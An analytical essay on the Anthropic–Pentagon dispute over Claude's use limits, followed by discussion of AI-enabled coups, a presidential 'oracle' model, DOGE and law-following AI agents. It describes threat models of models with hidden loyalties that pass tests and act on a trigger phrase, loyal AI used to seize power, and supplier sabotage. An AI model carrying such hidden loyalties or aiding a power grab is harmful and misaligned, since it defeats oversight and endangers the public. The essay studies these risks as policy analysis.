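The strongest part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning is that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply changed versions. The court found this sufficient even though the government gave up its claim about altering deployed models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same is true of any supplier of a language model, so it is a better reason to test all of them carefully than to exclude one.

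Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. This would have given the Pentagon more freedom than the contract alone, although it would have involved a company employee in military decisions, and an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for someone to answer the phone.

The objection to giving a private company a veto is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. It doesn't justify making an airline that carries troops stop using Claude to answer passengers' questions, as Hegseth's ban on contractors, read literally, required. The objection is stronger while the military is changing suppliers, because a company whose product takes half a year to replace has some leverage, whether or not it means to use it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and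 fought a war during that time.

The "all lawful uses" clause also sets a weaker limit than it seems. The Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite, so the clause might allow a weapon that violates the directive but no statute.

### Old laws and unreliable models

Amodei objected to the two uses for different reasons. He argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

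The argument about surveillance is fairly strong. American law mostly restricts how agencies collect information and does less to restrict how they combine information they already hold or can buy. Suppose an agency wants to use purchased location data and public posts to profile a million people who attended protests. If an analyst needs two hours for each profile, the work would take 1,000 analysts about a year. If a model needs a minute, 1,000 copies of it could finish in about 17 hours. The cost of labour used to protect most of the protesters from being profiled, even without a law against it.

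Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. If so, a clause banning both would hardly restrict the Pentagon. Officials could reply that people disagree about what "mass surveillance" means, and that a vague clause lets a company dispute ordinary intelligence work. The two sides could have addressed much of this objection by defining the terms, and their last emails suggest they were trying to.

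The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, so the case for a ban can't easily rest on the claim that nobody foresaw the problem. It depends on reliability instead. The government's lawyers unintentionally supported Anthropic on this point. They told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the Pentagon can't test a model well enough to rule out sabotage, it probably can't test one well enough to let it choose whom to kill.

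A model can be quite accurate and still be too dangerous for this. Suppose it mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter, and the military uses it over a town with 20,000 civilians and 50 fighters. Even if it finds every fighter, it will also mark 20 civilians, so more than a quarter of its targets will be wrong. As with Maven, it also matters how often people make the same mistake. If soldiers in the same town would mistake 40 civilians for fighters, banning the model could lead to more civilian deaths.

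An objection based on reliability should be dropped once the technology is reliable enough. Amodei seemed to accept this when he said some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could safely do. Better technology won't remove the objection to mass surveillance, because a more capable model lets an agency watch more people.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, but OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer".

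In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. He was attacking a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. In principle, a technical safeguard could restrain the military more than Anthropic's contract did, because software that blocks forbidden requests works even when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing. Claude Gov had no such safeguard. Its monitoring recorded risk scores but couldn't intervene. However, a blocking system would do little to restrain the military if the military could switch it off, or if it permitted everything the military's lawyers considered legal.

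Not all of the companies' staff shared their employers' readiness to sign. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

### Who should set the limits

Suppose the Pentagon wants to send drones into a foreign city to kill members of an armed group, with software choosing each target. Four institutions might decide whether to allow this.

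*The elected executive.* Unlike Amodei, the president was elected, and voters can remove his party. He also has the intelligence about the armed group and commands the people who would launch the drones. After the April ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. But an executive that sets its own limits can loosen them whenever they become inconvenient, as Hegseth did in his memo with restrictions his department had accepted for two years. The military could also keep the results of the drone mission secret, which would prevent voters from punishing a mistake.

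As the supplier, Anthropic knows how Claude fails better than military commanders do, and it can refuse before the first strike, when a refusal does the most good. It can also resist an executive branch that wants fewer limits. But the Pentagon can replace Anthropic, and has already replaced it with OpenAI. A company may also change its terms to win a contract or please its investors, and the public has no say in that.

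A supplier can set limits in a contract or train them into the model. A contract is explicit and the customer can negotiate over it, but in this case the supplier couldn't enforce it. A trained limit applies even when nobody is monitoring the model's use, which is the appeal of models trained to refuse unlawful orders. But it is less precise than a contract, and a model trained not to pick human targets might also refuse to help plan a hospital's defence against an armed group. Outsiders can't easily check what else the company has trained the model to do, so the Pentagon's general worry about hidden behaviour is reasonable, even though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned any.

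Judges don't answer to the president or the company, and they can demand evidence. The government's claim that Anthropic could sabotage Claude in mid-operation did not hold up when the government had to defend it before Judge Lin. But courts act only when someone sues, and people living where the drones operate would have little chance of bringing a case in America. Judges also defer to the military in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a conflict, and chose not to interfere. The two courts ruled on purchasing law, fair procedure and free speech, and neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

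The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and control their funding. A statute would bind every supplier and stay in force when the defence secretary changed, and members would have to debate it in public. Its wording can matter a great deal, as the Anthropic cases show. The company won under a law about "an adversary" and lost under one about "any person", though Congress wrote neither with this kind of dispute in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

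Congress is slow, though, and the president can veto limits on his own power, including restrictions on the Pentagon. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Senator Mark Kelly's June 2026 bill on human responsibility in defence systems faces that obstacle.

Congress would be the best of the four to set the basic limits, because it can make them public and apply them to everyone. Until it does, a supplier's refusal at least forces the government to argue for what it wants, as it had to in this case. A law on human responsibility would also need to say whether an officer must approve each target or only answer for the mission afterwards. Under the second definition, the drones could enter the city and choose their own targets as soon as someone signed the order.

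## When AI replaces officials and soldiers who could refuse

Rules that keep a human in command depend on the commander being trustworthy, or on somebody further down refusing a bad order. A drone won't refuse unless its designers have built it to. An untrustworthy commander with firm control over an army of drones could therefore be more dangerous than one with an army of soldiers. Much the same is true of software that replaces police analysts or immigration officers.

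### Why rulers need cooperation

A ruler who wants to jail 10,000 opponents needs people to find them, drive the vans and guard the cells. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, police and soldiers limit a government in two ways. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let others do it, if it does too much harm to them or to the communities they come from. Automation weakens both checks by reducing the number of police and soldiers the government needs.

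Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. Campaigns succeeded more often when members of the security forces changed sides. This may be partly because soldiers abandon governments they already expect to fall. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that officers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing the main radio station, and a unit that openly refuses to cooperate can undermine that impression.

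In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded nearly all the country's armed forces. But some tank crews sided with Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where he was holding out. The coup collapsed on its third day.

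Two years earlier in Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison for five years. On the night of 3 June 1989, the 38th joined the troops who forced their way into the city and killed hundreds of civilians, perhaps many more. The army could replace one general, but in Moscow several units visibly hesitated at once.

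Machines could make refusal both rarer and all or nothing. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a one in ten chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. If they decide independently, about 100 will refuse, and the rest will notice. If 1,000 drones instead run copies of one model with the same one in ten chance of refusing, and the copies all respond alike, there is a nine in ten chance that none will refuse. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent either, but they don't all share one set of reasons.

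Disobedience can also be harmful. A colonel who stages a coup is disobeying the lawful government, and perfectly obedient drones would stop him, but they would not stop a president who ordered the coup himself. Human soldiers also carry out terrible orders. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and a machine that refused to shoot unarmed people would have been much better than those soldiers.

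Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as scandals that employees and officers exposed. Government AI will not leak by default, because its designers will have to build it to keep secrets. Officials who know this may prefer to give it their most controversial work.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI more capable than people to seize power. It describes three routes, which plotters could combine.

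| Route | How it could work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Once he no longer needs human support, he orders them to seize or keep power. | Rules that government AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup; no single person in control of the whole force |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone at an AI company trains a system to serve him secretly. It passes the army's tests, spreads through the forces and acts on his signal. | Audits for hidden loyalties, tight security around training, several independent suppliers |
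| Exclusive access | A company executive or official keeps the most capable system to himself. He uses it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until he is strong enough to take over. | Shared access for several institutions, limits on internal use, outside oversight of the project |

The first route, replacing soldiers with AI, would be the easiest to see coming, because an army can hardly do it in secret. A leader could still defend each step as saving money or keeping up with a rival. Hidden loyalties in AI systems are much harder to spot. If a drone behaves normally until it receives a particular phrase, testers could run millions of ordinary missions without discovering its hidden loyalty. The person who planted it wouldn't need to hold public office.

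The risk from exclusive access depends heavily on how far ahead one project gets. If AI advances quickly, a lead of a few months could be a large advantage. Davidson has also studied how fast AI might advance (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own AI systems internally, describes an unplanned version in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and power gradually passes to whoever controls that AI.

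No coup of this kind has happened. A plotter with some loyal machines would still face the rest of the army, but Davidson and his co-authors argue that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces stayed out. This fits Singh's account of officers who wait to see who is winning. The plotter would also have to run the country afterwards, and workers at power stations and hospitals could strike. That check would weaken too if AI did much of their work.

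Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that hidden loyalties will compromise a whole army, but more likely that they will compromise part of it. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, an army with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of everything. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14%. Whether that is safer depends on what a third of the army's drones could do by themselves.

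### A president's preferences in every office

A leader could gain a great deal of control without a coup. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who used to work at the US Justice Department, describes how an American president might do this within existing constitutional doctrine. The title refers to the *unitary executive* theory, which holds that the president must control all the power of the executive branch. Courts have mostly argued about whether the president may dismiss officials. In practice, a president can't know what nearly three million employees are doing, and they may delay, misread or never hear of the president's instructions.

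Rozenshtein's mechanism has several steps:

- The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones.
- Agencies run their memos and proposed decisions through it, and officials may need its approval before they act.
- Staff regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model when he disagrees.

The president could then have an "opinion" on matters he has never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Rozenshtein, in conversation with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the model an oracle. Unlike Bostrom's oracle, it could block an official's decision as well as answer her questions.

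The lecture describes four other ways AI could strengthen the presidency: longer emergencies, personalised government messaging, secret security operations too fast to oversee, and near-perfect enforcement. Near-perfect enforcement can change a law's effect without a vote. Suppose Congress sets a $5,000 fine for an offence that officials detect once in 50 times, so that each offence costs $100 on average. If software detects every offence, the average rises to $5,000. Congress may have chosen the high fine only because it expected officials to catch few people and overlook trivial cases.

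The case for such control is that voters elect the president, not the civil service. In 2020 the Supreme Court reasoned that the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the entire nation. If a president wins on a promise to speed up building permits and officials who dislike the policy delay the applications, voters don't get the policy they voted for. Goldsmith, a law professor, asks why this control should be called dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

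Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system obeys the law, and that people who like the idea should imagine the other party using it. He also mentions a different view of democracy, in which the public's will is expressed through the balance between president, Congress and civil service. That seems the stronger reply, because officials carry out statutes as well as presidential wishes, and voters elected the Congress that passed them. The oracle's opinions also have weak democratic authority, because voters chose a person who can change his mind when he hears the facts, rather than a model's guess about what he would say.

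Goldsmith doubts that a model could accurately guess what a president wants. He asks if a model could have predicted whether President Trump wanted a second strike on a suspected drug boat. Rozenshtein grants that Trump's preferences are unstable, but expects the model to matter most in routine decisions that no political appointee has time to follow. He says that even a 10% increase in a president's power would be a very big change.

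*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that the law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and that they may fear prosecution under a later president if they comply. Neither incentive applies to software. It may also act before a court can issue an injunction, and if it acts online, its victims may not be able to prove that the government was responsible.

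### What federal agencies have done so far

The best-known attempt came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led informally in early 2025. That January the administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein's lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, to sort the replies, and later used AI to assess from employees' accounts of their week whether their work was essential. He told Goldsmith, more cautiously, that he didn't know how far DOGE got and that much of its work was a shambles, and he gives no example of software dismissing anyone.

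Elsewhere, AI does narrower jobs. The FBI uses algorithms to rate thousands of tip-line calls a day for threat and credibility, which helps agents decide where to look. The federal cybersecurity agency's systems act on their own, blocking more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, and few people would want an official to approve each one.

*AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" with which DOGE intended to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Software could help lawyers find obsolete or duplicate rules, but setting a target of half decides much of the outcome before anyone runs the software. The essay also found little sign of savings and few successful examples of automation. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* likewise reports that the most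 advanced systems have yet to transform the executive branch.

### When the aim is the problem

Schneier and Sanders blame the problems with DOGE on the aims of the people in charge rather than on the AI. Accurate software makes bias that comes from leaders' aims worse, unlike bias from skewed data or from a judge's uneven use of advice. Rozenshtein gives the example of a model that scores every asylum application, which one president could tune to refuse everyone and another to admit everyone.

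Suppose 50 officers decide 20 asylum claims each, and eight of each officer's claims meet the legal test, 400 in all. The government signals that it wants more refusals. Twenty officers comply and refuse half of their valid claims, so 80 people are wrongly refused asylum. If the government instead raises the cut-off in a scoring system and the software refuses half of all valid claims, 200 people are wrongly refused. In this example, 120 fewer people are wrongly refused when officers decide, because the officers differ in ways Sunstein would call noise.

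An illegal cut-off, like other consistent errors, is easier to correct than the separate errors of 20 officers, but only if someone outside the agency can see it and bring a case.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them, even if told to. The agents they have in mind could do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too bad for its user. A henchman would not fear prison for itself, so it would lack one of the main reasons human officials obey the law.

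Replacing officials with AI could also make it harder for people to get compensation when they are harmed. If a human prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner can't sue it, because it isn't a legal person, and a state with strong immunity may owe him nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and to keep agents out of sensitive government posts until someone has shown that they reliably obey the law.

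Under proposals for law-following AI agents, constitutional rights, serious crimes and basic duties not to injure people matter most. Agents wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly, and might sometimes take an action that is only possibly illegal. In older proposals, programmers would translate each law into code. Current language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, and an agent could consult a lawyer in a hard case.

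How the agent should judge legality is less settled. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach conclusions that almost no lawyers share. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, provided it ignores the chance that someone will bribe the judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon. But many questions about presidential power never reach a court, so the agent would have few rulings on them to learn from.

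Someone also has to resolve disputes about the law. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require AI agents that would sometimes reject those interpretations. They also don't want one district judge to be able to change the behaviour of every government agent, so they suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such cases first.

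### An order to detain protesters

Suppose 2,000 people with a permit protest peacefully outside a federal building. A cabinet secretary tells an AI agent to pick out 300 of them from camera footage, prepare the arrest papers and send officers to detain them overnight.

A henchman would ask whether the secretary might get into trouble, and a promised pardon could remove that concern. A law-following agent would start with the Constitution, which protects peaceful assembly and requires good reason to believe that each person arrested has committed a crime, so it would ask what each of the 300 had done. If the footage shows ten people smashing windows, the agent could prepare papers for those ten, refuse to prepare them for the other 290 and record the order.

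The secretary then produces a government legal opinion that declares the whole gathering a riot. If the agent must accept the opinion, its refusal is worth very little. If it instead predicts what a court would say, it will probably still refuse, since a judge would want evidence about each person. The agent might have real doubt if part of the crowd had moved into a street that the permit may not cover. It could then wait and ask a judge, because police can clear the street in the meantime without detaining anyone.

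A dishonest secretary could also give the agent a false report that the crowd is armed. Or he could divide the work, asking one agent to list those present "for crowd safety", a second to hire buses and a third to book space in a jail. Each request looks lawful by itself. A shared record of related orders would make this harder, and so would police officers at the end of the chain who can see that the crowd is peaceful.

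The secretary could also ignore the agent's refusal and order human officers to make the arrests. He would then need the cooperation of several hundred people, as earlier rulers did.

### Who controls the refusal?

Critics can reply that letting an AI agent refuse orders only moves the power. The company that trains the agent may decide which orders a government can carry out, a worry the Pentagon also raised about Anthropic's limits. If the company doesn't decide, the agent does, based on its own reading of the law. Neither is elected, and a mistaken reading could halt work in every office that uses the same model.

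Published rules would solve part of this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a law passed by elected representatives is a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a developer. Congress could list the laws that agents must follow, and an independent body could publish several thousand test orders with the expected responses. This would make it easier to catch a company that added its own limits. The rules won't remove all discretion, because lawyers disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable" search.

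Using several suppliers would keep one company's mistake from stopping everything. If two of three independent models find an order lawful, for example, the agency could refer the third's refusal to a lawyer. But models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. A government that is free to choose will also be tempted to buy the most compliant model, so the duty to refuse unlawful orders would have to bind every supplier.

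Courts could correct an AI agent's wrong refusal, and their decisions would give other agents precedents to follow. But courts would be too slow for air defence, so the duty to refuse has to be narrower there than in a police department.

*Human confirmation* is quicker. An agency could let a named official overrule the agent's refusal if she signs her reasons and sends them to an inspector outside the agency. But as Xu's case showed, a determined leader can keep replacing the official until he finds one who will sign. Requiring people to carry out the refused order themselves would be a stronger check, because the leader would then need many people to sign and act.

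Designing AI agents to follow the law doesn't help if they only seem to follow it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to verify that agents obey the law before giving them government power. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal basis for such agents and technical obstacles to building them. Tests might miss an agent with a hidden loyalty, because it would presumably refuse every illegal order while being tested. Even supporters such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe the technology as "plausibly desirable". A law-following agent could also enforce bad laws. If a legislature bans protests, the agent could help arrest the protesters, while some human officers might refuse.

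A government could avoid many of these problems by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a general ban, because the government would lose better services, officials would lack tools to oversee other people's AI, and the country would be at a disadvantage against rivals. A narrower limit would keep more of these benefits. A state could let software calculate pensions and block hackers while keeping enough human police and soldiers that nobody could detain a crowd or seize a parliament without them.
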